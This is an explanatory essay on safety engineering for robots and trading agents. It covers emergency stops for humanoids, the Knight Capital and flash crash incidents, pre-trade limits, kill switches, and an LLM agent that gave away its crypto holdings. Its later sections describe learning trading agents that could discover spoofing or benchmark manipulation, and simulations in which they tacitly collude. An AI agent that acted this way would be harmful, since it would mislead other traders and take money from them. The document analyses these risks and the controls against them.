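Functional safety mostly concerns faults. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers cases where nothing has broken, which Koopman calls functional insufficiencies. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They change the design to address known hazards, and search for unknown ones through analysis and road testing. A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk should have been listed as a known hazard before the Tempe crash. Deciding when to stop searching is hard because nobody can count the scenarios that are still missing.

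The British guide BS 8611, first published in 2016, applies hazard analysis to ethical hazards, such as a care robot that deceives a patient into thinking it is fond of them. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, call this kind of ethical risk assessment the cornerstone of governing such machines. They want developers to assess every robot and AI system, then redesign it to reduce the risks they find. This would make it an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. Engineers can list ethical hazards much as they list physical ones, but estimating the risks is harder, because they can measure the force of a blow and have no comparable unit for misplaced affection. The guide is probably more useful for making designers notice such harms than for ranking them.

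Standards like these are voluntary unless a law or a customer makes them compulsory. The Machinery Regulation is binding, but it does not cover ordinary road vehicles. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. An amendment in July 2026 left that date unchanged, as Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) confirms. The amendment concerns machines in which AI performs a safety function. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the example of a vision system that detects people. A machine with such a system might have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must now write the relevant requirements of the AI Act into the machinery rules, to apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission has yet to adopt the text that will determine how strict those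 requirements are.

### When the safe state is to keep moving

Stopping a robot doesn't always make it safe, as everything so far has assumed. An arm bolted to the floor is safe once it stops, unless it is pressing on someone, but a humanoid on two legs may not be. The usual electrical standards require an emergency stop to end with the power to the motors off, either immediately or after a controlled stop, and a humanoid falls over if the power is cut immediately.

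If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid rod, its head hits the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres a second, about 11 times the speed limit worked out above for a light arm touching someone's chest. A real robot bends as it falls, so this figure is only a rough guide. To stay clear of a fall, people would have to keep at least the robot's height away from it, which is too far for it to hand them a tool.

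The Machinery Regulation seems to rule out an emergency stop that simply cuts a humanoid robot's power. An emergency stop must work "without creating additional risks", a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and machines must be stable enough not to fall over. The regulation does allow an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could crouch or sit down before its power goes off. But this takes a second or two and requires working joints and balance software, and someone may be pressing the button because one of those has failed.

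Mint reported on several makers' approaches to safety from a trade show in Chicago. Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a 176-pound humanoid that moves to recover its balance when it detects a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If that fails, the company's founder says, the robot collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This should shrink the area in which it can hit someone, but it wouldn't protect a person kneeling at its feet, and the founder gave no test results. Dexmate puts its robots on wheels, with the battery and electronics low in the base. This approach ranks higher in the regulation's order of priorities because it removes most of the hazard instead of managing it, but the robots can't climb stairs or cross rough ground. Cobot also uses wheels, keeps its robots to walking speed and gives them a weak grip. Noble Machines has kept the legs on its robot, which it intends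 for dangerous places such as mines. It argues that the greatest gain in safety there comes from not sending a person.

In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, David Brandt, technology chief at Universal Robots, doubts that the human shape is worth the trouble. He argues that every extra joint adds motors, sensors and software that can fail, and that a robot's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. If a robot needs all its joints and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through a year, a six-jointed arm has a 99.4 per cent chance and a robot with 40 joints about 96 per cent. Brandt's employer sells robot arms that compete with humanoids, and his figure of about 200 degrees of freedom for a typical humanoid is far above the few dozen of many current models. The multiplication is correct if the failures are independent, but it overstates the danger when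 a robot can stay upright after a joint fails, for instance in a finger.

### Controllers that nobody can list

A conventional welding robot repeats the same path every time, so engineers can work out what it will do. Many humanoids use controllers trained on data, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, none with a function that an engineer could name. Failure modes and effects analysis is hard to apply to these controllers because it starts from a list of parts and what each part is for. Testing can show only what a controller did in the situations that engineers tried.

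The usual remedy is to limit what the robot can do instead of analysing its controller. The European Union's Machinery Regulation takes this approach. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and learning must not alter its settings in ways that could create a hazard. People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and it must record data about its safety decisions. This approach works well for a robot arm, because a separate controller can enforce a speed limit and a boundary whatever the learned program commands, and cut the power if the arm exceeds them.

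Humanoids undermine this arrangement because a safe response may require them to step sideways or crouch without falling. The safety controller then needs much of the same information about balance and surroundings as the main one, so it is no longer small and easy to check. Amit Goel of Nvidia, which has announced a safety system for humanoids, told the reporter at the Chicago show that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often and in detail. Fort Robotics wants to supply robots with a person's location and pose, partly from sensors mounted around the workspace. Richer information would allow a robot to do something better than freeze or fall, but it would also make the safety function depend on software that recognises people, which failed in both Uber's and Cruise's cars.

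Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component that uses machine learning and changes its own behaviour always needs an independent assessment. The assessors won't have a complete list of its possible behaviours either. For now this affects few products. In a memorandum reproduced by the Department for the Economy, the British government expects relatively few machines to meet the AI Act's definition of high risk.

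### The standard for robots that balance

No published ISO safety standard covers industrial robots that have to balance. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover factories. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, while fewer addressed standards or cybersecurity. It also found that safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology is developing.

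An ISO working group is writing the missing standard, ISO 25785-1. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, described the project in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They struggled to agree on what counts as a humanoid, so the standard will cover any industrial mobile robot that may fall over without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. The component maker Novanta, which has a seat on the group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the aim is to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That leaves room for ideas like Neura's controlled collapse, but assessors will have more to judge case by case.

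By mid-2026 the text had reached committee draft, according to ISO, with wider comment and voting still to come. DIN, the German standards body, also lists a planned European version. Franklin gave May 2028 as the target for publication. The Machinery Regulation will have applied for about 16 months by then, so companies that sell balancing robots in Europe during that time will have to show that they meet its requirements without a standard written for such machines.

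The ISO standard will apply only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It would not have covered the performing humanoid that kicked a child, and it would not cover the household robots that several makers hope to sell.

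## What happens when a trading agent malfunctions, and what stops it?

A trading agent is easier to stop safely than a humanoid robot, which can fall on someone when it is switched off. But stopping the agent does not undo its trades. Its owner still has the shares it bought, and their prices may drop before the owner can sell them. An agent that sends thousands of orders a minute can do most of its damage before people work out what is wrong.

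### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, traces the fault back nine years.

The fault was in a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares traded and stop the smaller orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

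In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, so the flag still activated Power Peg on the eighth. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

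The first sign of trouble came at 8.01am on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff. The 97 emails mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

When the market opened, the eighth server began to process customers' orders. Without a working counter, it kept sending new orders to the market after each customer's order was complete. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back.

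Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the flag began to activate Power Peg on those servers too.

This was a malfunction because the router was designed to stop when an order was complete. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented it. That check probably would have worked, but it would not have protected Knight from a different fault. Ten months earlier, one of Knight's trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading after a weekend exercise. Knight responded with fixes for that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

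### What a limit would have done

A limit on orders works whatever the cause of the fault. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but it had never linked that limit to the software that sent orders, so the limit could not stop them. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones were coming from.

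The two sets of positions add up to $6.65 billion. Over 45 minutes, this is an average of

$6,650 million ÷ 45 ≈ $148 million a minute

At that rate, a $100 million cap would have blocked further orders after about 41 seconds (100 ÷ 148 × 60). If losses were proportional to positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. The account's $2 million limit would have blocked orders in less than a second if Knight had linked it to order entry. Both would probably have taken somewhat longer, because the rate in the first few minutes was probably below average. Orders sped up after Knight removed the new code.

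A firm limit as low as $2 million might sometimes have stopped legitimate business, because the account also held positions left over from ordinary trading. A more precise check would compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next order is wrong, however small. Knight had no such check, although another part of its system had registered that the customers' orders were complete.

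### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's losses came from one faulty program, but the flash crash two years earlier seems to have come from many programs that were each doing what their owners intended. American share prices fell by about 5 per cent in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within a quarter of an hour, with no news to explain either move. Investigators have not found a malfunction, but one is possible because outsiders have not seen the code of most of the programs involved.

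The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report that autumn. According to a summary in the trade magazine FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, traders were already nervous about European government debt. At 2.32 pm a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the fund was apparently protecting itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program set sales at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price.

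This rule is weak because a high volume of trading does not always mean there are plenty of buyers. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth, the volume might double to 40,000 without any new investors who want to keep them. The program would then sell 3,600.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold much, bought some of the fund's E-Mini futures contracts and soon began to sell them. In 14 seconds just before the low point, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to $58 million. Other traders were buying the cheap futures and selling shares, or units in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the futures.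 This spread the fall to the stock market.

At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic control at CME, the company that runs the E-Mini market, paused trading for five seconds. E-Mini prices then steadied and began to rise.

Individual shares had a separate crisis after the pause. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically because prices were moving so far, and staff had to decide whether the data were wrong or a disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms stopped offering to buy. In some shares, the only remaining offers were "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post to meet a duty to quote and don't expect anyone to accept. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled the trades made at prices more than 60 per cent away from their level before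 the crash. The cancelled trades involved more than 20,000 orders.

The flash crash probably involved correct programs doing damage together, which was not clearly true of any of the robot accidents. The fund's program sold its set share of the trading volume, the high-frequency programs kept their holdings small, and the shutdowns protected the firms that used them. Together, they left the market with many sellers and very few buyers.

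### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010) rejected the emphasis on the fund's sale. It said the fund made less than 5 per cent of all sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest, and more than half of the fund's sales came while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its market, but the regulators' figures support its claim about the timing, since the fund had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2.45.

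The 5 per cent figure is less persuasive, because total sales include the contracts that high-frequency traders were passing among themselves. A more revealing comparison is with trading by investors who meant to keep their positions. According to FOW, they sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000 between 2.32 and 2.45, a gap of 30,000. The fund's sales alone were larger than this gap. They were probably a large part of the cause but not sufficient on their own, since prices rose after the pause while the same program was still selling.

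In 2015 the American government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for "spoofing", which means placing orders to mislead others, with no intention of completing them. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) used a record of the E-Mini orders, timed to the millisecond, to test whether he caused the crash. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later prices. They concluded that he was very unlikely to have caused the crash, although they could not rule out that some programs were watching for such distant orders. Their results fit the regulators' original explanation.

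*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) suggests that the trading that links markets broke down. Traders normally keep an investment's price similar on different exchanges by buying where it is low and selling where it is high. If they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in one place. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. The paper's explanation is compatible with the regulators' account, since it explains why one sale could have such a large effect.

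The reason for the recovery is also uncertain. During CME's pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place (IFM, 2011). CME argues that the pause gave buyers time to return. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade body, the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal afterwards, but there were still far fewer orders waiting than before.

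Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation for the recovery. Reports of SPY trades had been reaching the market later and later, and when the delay hit 90 seconds the system began to label them as late. The recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could finally tell which prices were out of date. The labelling began shortly after the pause, so the two effects are hard to separate, and Aldrich and colleagues do not rule out that the recovery needed both.

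### Checks before an order leaves

When Knight failed, the SEC already had a rule meant to prevent such failures. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a customer's or the firm's preset credit or capital limit, are clearly wrong in price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply.

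In March 2012, five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified only that the company had "processes" to comply with the rule. Its reviewers had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with that question. Knight accepted a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

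The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in 2018, are more specific. They require limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on how many times a strategy can repeat before the system switches it off and a person has to switch it back on. A limit on repeats could have stopped Power Peg even if each of its orders looked normal.

On 2 May 2022, such checks stopped only part of a mistaken order at Citigroup. A trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to a program designed to sell it in portions over the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the program had sold $1.4 billion, about 24 times the intended amount, and share prices in several European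 countries had briefly dropped.

British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 after finding that the bank had no control that would reject the whole basket, and that the trader could dismiss a pop-up full of warnings without reading them all. Engineers rank warnings last among safety measures for machines because people can ignore them, and a pop-up is a poor substitute for a block for the same reason. The bank's controls stopped more than half of the order, but a $1 billion cap on any basket would have stopped all of it and still allowed a $58 million sale. The selling program's slow pace probably limited the damage more than the controls did, since less than 1 per cent of what reached the program had gone to market when the trader cancelled.

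### Kill switches

Preset limits don't stop every fault, because a fault can stay within them or a limit can be badly set. A kill switch lets a firm stop its agent at once, usually by cancelling all its orders. Under the European Union's rules, a trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders immediately, on every exchange it uses, and to identify which program and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Exchanges need a similar power over their members' orders, in case a firm can't cancel them itself.

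Knight's staff had 45 minutes, plenty of time to disconnect the router, but they had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and the SEC criticised Knight for this. Disconnecting a broker's main router also holds up customers' legitimate orders, so staff may reasonably hesitate unless someone has already decided what should trigger a disconnection. A kill switch also cannot reverse completed trades. At Knight's average rate, using one after ten minutes would still have left the firm with about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions.

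Firms can remove the hesitation by making a kill switch automatic. One firm's shutdown hardly affects the rest of the market, but the flash crash showed that when many firms' systems shut down together, they take away the buyers that everyone else needs. The SEC and CFTC drew this lesson in their joint report. A control can therefore make each firm safer while making the whole market more fragile.

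### Price bands and circuit breakers

Exchanges can act on prices across the whole market, which no single firm can do. A circuit breaker halts trading after a set price move. The flash crash did not trigger the market-wide circuit breakers then in force, so in June 2010 exchanges began introducing them for individual shares. These stopped trading in a share for five minutes after its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

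Price bands have since replaced these. A band is a range around a share's average price over the previous few minutes, typically 5 per cent either way for a large company. Exchanges do not allow trades outside the band, which would have prevented anyone from selling Accenture shares for one cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

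The United States also reset its market-wide circuit breakers in 2013. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, except near the end of the day. If it reaches 20 per cent, the market closes until the next day. The main indexes were down 9 to 10 per cent at the low point of the flash crash, so a similar fall would probably trigger the first halt today.

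Controls on prices would have stopped much less of Knight's trading. The SEC found that in 37 of the 154 stocks involved, prices moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight did most of the trading. Many of its other trades would have stayed inside a price band, especially where prices drifted slowly and the band moved with them. Limits inside each firm could not have prevented the flash crash, because it could happen without any firm exceeding its own limits.

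Halts can also cause confusion between markets. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints an SEC research note, reports that E-Mini futures fell by their 5 per cent limit before the stock market opened on 24 August 2015. Trading in them stopped from 9.25 until the opening at 9.30, when traders most wanted to know where prices were heading. SPY then opened 5.2 per cent down. The price bands caused more than 1,200 pauses in individual shares and funds that day. These pauses probably prolonged some of the strange prices they were meant to prevent, because traders found it hard to judge what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading.

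### Can a halt hasten selling?

Investors who expect a trading halt may rush to sell while they still can. Economists call this the magnet effect, because prices seem to move faster as they approach the threshold for a halt. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994, and China appeared to provide an example in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The index fell past both thresholds on the circuit breaker's first day. It did so again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night and said it had produced a magnet effect.

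Chinese shares were already falling, so some of this selling would have happened anyway. The thresholds were also unusually close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would stop trading until the next day, which gave investors a good reason to sell quickly.

The American thresholds are 6 and 7 percentage points apart. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, the S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent on four days and trading stopped each time, but the fall never reached 13 per cent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later found no significant magnet effect on those days. Its members were partly judging their own rules, and four halts are a small sample, but the comparison with China suggests that the danger depends heavily on the gap between thresholds and the length of the halt.

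A five-second pause should cause even less of a rush, since nobody has much to fear from waiting that long, but it may be too short to help. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee that reviewed the flash crash for the regulators thought the CME pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news. Programs can reset in that time, but people need longer to find out what has happened and decide what to do.

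### The bot that gave away its holdings

Large firms have had many years to build these controls, but hobbyists can now give a language-model agent a wallet and let it trade without them. On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched an agent called Lobstar Wilde with $50,000 of the cryptocurrency Solana and an account on the social network X. He told it to make no mistakes. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he wanted it to turn the money into $1 million, and he deliberately concentrated on giving it desires and autonomy rather than restricting it.

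Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency named after the bot and gave the bot 5 per cent of the supply. The bot began sending small amounts to people who asked for help. Two days after the launch, a user claimed his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 Solana coins for treatment. The bot tried to send about $300 worth of its own currency but sent everything it had, about 53 million tokens.

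Reports of the loss vary widely. At the market price, the tokens were worth about $441,000. A post by the bot, quoted by ForkLog, gave the loss as a quarter of a million dollars. The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the loss to a misreading of the request. Pash gives a more detailed account with a different cause. He says the bot's session crashed because a software tool's name was too long. When he restarted it, the bot still had its notes and personality files but had lost the conversation that recorded its existing holdings. It bought a small number of tokens to give away, checked its balance, and treated the whole balance as the new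 purchase. Nobody else appears to have verified this account, but it explains why the bot sent exactly what it owned.

If Pash is right, telling the bot to make no mistakes could not have helped, because the transfer was correct given the information the bot had. Subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance afterwards would have fixed only one fault. A cap of $500 per transfer, enforced by the wallet and outside the language model's control, would have blocked the transfer whatever the cause. Such a cap matters more in cryptocurrency than on a stock exchange, because cryptocurrency transfers are irreversible, whereas the exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the flash crash.

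### Agents for ordinary investors

In 2026 several American companies began letting ordinary customers trade through AI agents. The comparison website Finder read the published terms of five of them and found that under all five, the customer bears the loss if an agent makes a bad trade. The controls described in the terms vary much more.

| Service | Controls described in its terms |
|---|---|
| Robinhood | Separate account that the customer funds, a notification for each trade, and the option to disconnect at any time |
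| Public | Customer approves each agent before it starts, and the agent can act only inside the brokerage account |
| SoFi (Composer) | Customer sets the trading rules in advance and can test them on past data |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account, with customer-set limits on capital, assets and trade size |
| Webull | Agent connects to the customer's main account, with no separate account described |

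Coinbase's limits on trade size come closest to the checks that Knight lacked, because they can block a trade before it happens. A separate account should limit the loss from a mistake to the money in that account, unless the agent can borrow. Robinhood's notifications come after each trade, as the figures on Knight's monitoring screen did, so they help only if the customer is watching and the agent makes its mistakes slowly.

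Brokers must also apply the SEC's market access rule to their customers' share orders. This should stop an agent from placing an order far larger than the customer can afford, but not from making a long series of smaller bad trades. American investor insurance doesn't cover such losses, because it pays out only when a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives asked the SEC whether a broker's duties still apply when another company's AI places the trade, but Finder had found no public reply.

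Finder doubts that any of the safeguards it recommends to customers would have prevented Lobstar Wilde's transfer, partly because it was over before anyone could react. That is a fair objection to activity feeds and notifications, but a limit on transfer size can work without anyone reacting.

### A kill switch for the whole market

In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says that financial firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She expects this could change quickly. Her main worry about trading is that AI agents at different firms might respond to the same event in similar ways. If they all sold at once, they could deepen a fall in prices even though each agent was within its limits.

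The Bank, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design lead to this kind of herding. Breeden said the work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a "meltdown". So far this is only a research question, though some headlines made it sound like a plan. A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which the Bank denied in a letter reported by Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

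A kill switch for faulty AI would be harder to design than a circuit breaker, which needs only a price. To stop only the faulty agents, the switch would need a way to identify their orders. European Union rules require each firm to know which program sent an order, but firms may also need to record which language model the program uses, because agents at many firms could share one. The switch would also have to cover enough of the market. In a contribution to the same conference published by the ECB (2026), Adrian warns that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets, where AI could speed up trading that is now slow.

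Stopping the faulty agents could also make a crash worse. If AI agents were providing many of the market's offers to buy, switching them off would remove those offers, as the automatic shutdowns did in May 2010. Halting all trading avoids this because it stops the sellers too, but it also prevents investors who have done nothing wrong from getting out. The simulations could test both designs on the same crash, though the results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble those that firms eventually use.

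## Can a trading agent that works as designed still do harm?

The programs in the flash crash seem to have caused damage together by accident. A program that learns from its own profits could do worse damage, because it may learn to make money by harming other traders. This could happen without any part of it malfunctioning and without anyone programming it to cheat. A cap on order size might not stop it, since each of its orders may be small.

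### From finding price gaps to creating them

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has studied the ethics of trading agents with his colleague Uday Rajan. Their main example is an agent built for arbitrage, which means profiting from differences in the price of the same asset. In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, Wellman (2016) ranks the actions such an agent might take by how aggressive they are.

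At the first level, the agent only searches for price gaps. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, describes a share that trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another. The agent buys in the first, sells in the second and keeps the $2. This mostly helps everyone else, because the trades push the two prices together. At the second level, the agent widens gaps by moving a price on purpose. At the third, it creates new gaps, perhaps by inventing financial products or by splitting trading between more markets. Wellman adds a fourth level, the malicious subversion of markets, and Kumar mentions hacking accounts to report false events.

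Spoofing belongs to the second level. Wellman illustrates it with a record, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, of a trader named Coscia. His system offered to buy 17 futures contracts at 115.86. Within a quarter of a second it also placed three offers to sell a total of 261 contracts at slightly higher prices. These made a price fall look likely, so other traders sold him the 17 contracts, and the system cancelled its offers to sell about 30 milliseconds later. It then did the reverse, placing orders to buy 309 contracts, which it also cancelled, and sold the 17 at 115.88. The whole sequence took 0.61 seconds.

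A learning agent could arrive at the same pattern by trial and error. Suppose its only reward is profit, and it sometimes places a large order at random and then cancels it. If cancelled offers to sell tend to come just before cheap purchases, the agent will raise its estimate of the value of such offers and place more of them. The estimate reflects that the orders are profitable, but not that this is because they mislead people. Wellman's group showed in simulations that a spoofing agent can move the price when other traders learn from the orders they see. In 2016, Wellman still listed as an open question whether a program could learn such strategies automatically.

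The harm begins at the second level, where the agent starts to give other traders false information. Identifying the harmful orders is harder, because honest traders also cancel orders, and any large order moves the price. One test is whether an order would still be worth placing if other traders could not see it. An honest offer to sell would be, because it could still find a buyer, but Coscia's 261 contracts would not. Engineers could run this test in a simulator by hiding the agent's waiting orders from the other traders and checking whether the agent still gains from placing them. The result would depend on how realistic the simulated traders were.

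At all four levels the agent's reward leaves out the other traders, much as the robot vacuum's left out the vase.

### An agent with something else to gain

*The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, by Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, considers a learning agent that holds a portfolio linked to a benchmark, a published price used to calculate what other contracts pay. Suppose the benchmark is a share's average price in the last minute of the day, and the agent's firm holds contracts that pay $10,000 for every dollar the benchmark rises. The agent buys enough shares in that minute to raise the benchmark by 50 cents, then loses $1,000 when it sells them the next morning. The contracts gain $5,000, so the firm is $4,000 better off. If the agent's reward is the firm's total wealth, it will learn to do this again.

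These purchases are real, so software that looks for cancelled orders would not flag them. Rewarding the agent only for the profit on its own trades would remove the incentive. But the firm may have included the portfolio in the reward for a good reason, such as letting the agent offset risks elsewhere in the business.

### Traders that learned not to compete

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that trading agents can learn harmful behaviour together. It simulates a market in which a new asset goes on sale in each round and expires at the end of it. A few speculators know exactly what the asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, so their orders are effectively random. Information-insensitive investors buy more when the price is below the asset's usual value and less when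 it is above. A market maker, a dealer that takes the other side of any unmatched orders, sets the price. It tries to keep its own holdings small and the price close to the asset's true value.

The speculators are programs that use Q-learning, the method described earlier for the robot vacuum. In each round, a program receives the current value and the previous round's price and value, then chooses how much to trade. Its reward is its profit. It cannot communicate with the other programs and has no information about their identities. The programs make many random trades at first and fewer random ones later.

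To judge the results, Dou and colleagues calculated two benchmarks. In the competitive one, each speculator makes as much as it can from the current round. In the other, the speculators act as a cartel and maximise their joint profit. A simplified example with two speculators and no noise shows the difference. Suppose the asset is usually worth $100 but is worth $112 this time, and each unit a speculator buys raises the price by $1.

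| | Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 each | $108 | $16 each |
| Cartel | 3 each | $106 | $18 each |
| One speculator cheats on the cartel | 4.5 and 3 | $107.50 | $20.25 for the cheat, $13.50 for the other |

Both speculators do better if they hold back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. Dou and colleagues measure how close the programs come to a cartel with

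Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. If each speculator in the example bought 3.5 units, the price would be $107 and each would make $17.50, so Δ = 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

The programs earned more than the competitive profit in a wide range of simulated markets, at other investors' expense. When speculators hold back, prices carry less of their information and stay further from the asset's true value. In the example, the cartel leaves the price $6 too low, compared with $4 under competition. The simulated markets also became less liquid, meaning an order of a given size moved the price more.

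### How a price can enforce a cartel

The programs reached this result in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, they behaved as if they were punishing cheats. In the example, a speculator that cheats gains an extra $2.25 once. If the other speculator then goes back to competing, both make $16 a round instead of $18, so the cheat loses $2 in each round of punishment. Two rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable, unless the speculator gives future profits very little weight.

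The speculators can't see each other's orders, so they have to detect cheating from the price. Suppose they start punishing whenever the price goes above $107. If random trading typically moves the price by 25 cents (one standard deviation), cheating will trigger punishment about 98 per cent of the time, and honest trading will do so extremely rarely. If random trading typically moves the price by $5, cheating will trigger punishment 54 per cent of the time and honest trading 42 per cent. The price is then almost useless as evidence of cheating, so the threat of punishment no longer works.

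This route also needs plenty of information-insensitive investors. Without them, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Speculators then have to trade cautiously anyway to hide their information, and they can learn too little from the price about whether any of them has cheated.

Dou and colleagues explain how Q-learning programs, which don't reason about punishment, came to act this way. Large trades look profitable early on, when the other programs are still trading at random. As random trading fades, all the programs make large trades at once, so their profits fall and they lower their estimates of what large trades earn. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that small trades earn more after a round in which the price moved only moderately. Small trades keep the next price movement moderate too, so the pattern sustains itself. After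 a big price movement, large trades still have the highest estimates, so all the programs switch to them for a while, which looks like retaliation to an outsider.

### Cautious for the wrong reason

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs held back because they had learned to underestimate the profit from larger trades. In the competitive case above, a speculator that buys 4 units makes $16 on average. If random buyers push the price up by another $10, to $118, the speculator loses $24. Ignoring future rounds for simplicity, a program that moves its estimate halfway towards each new result would cut its estimate from $16 to −$4. It would then rarely buy 4 units again, so it would have little chance to correct an estimate that bad luck had lowered.

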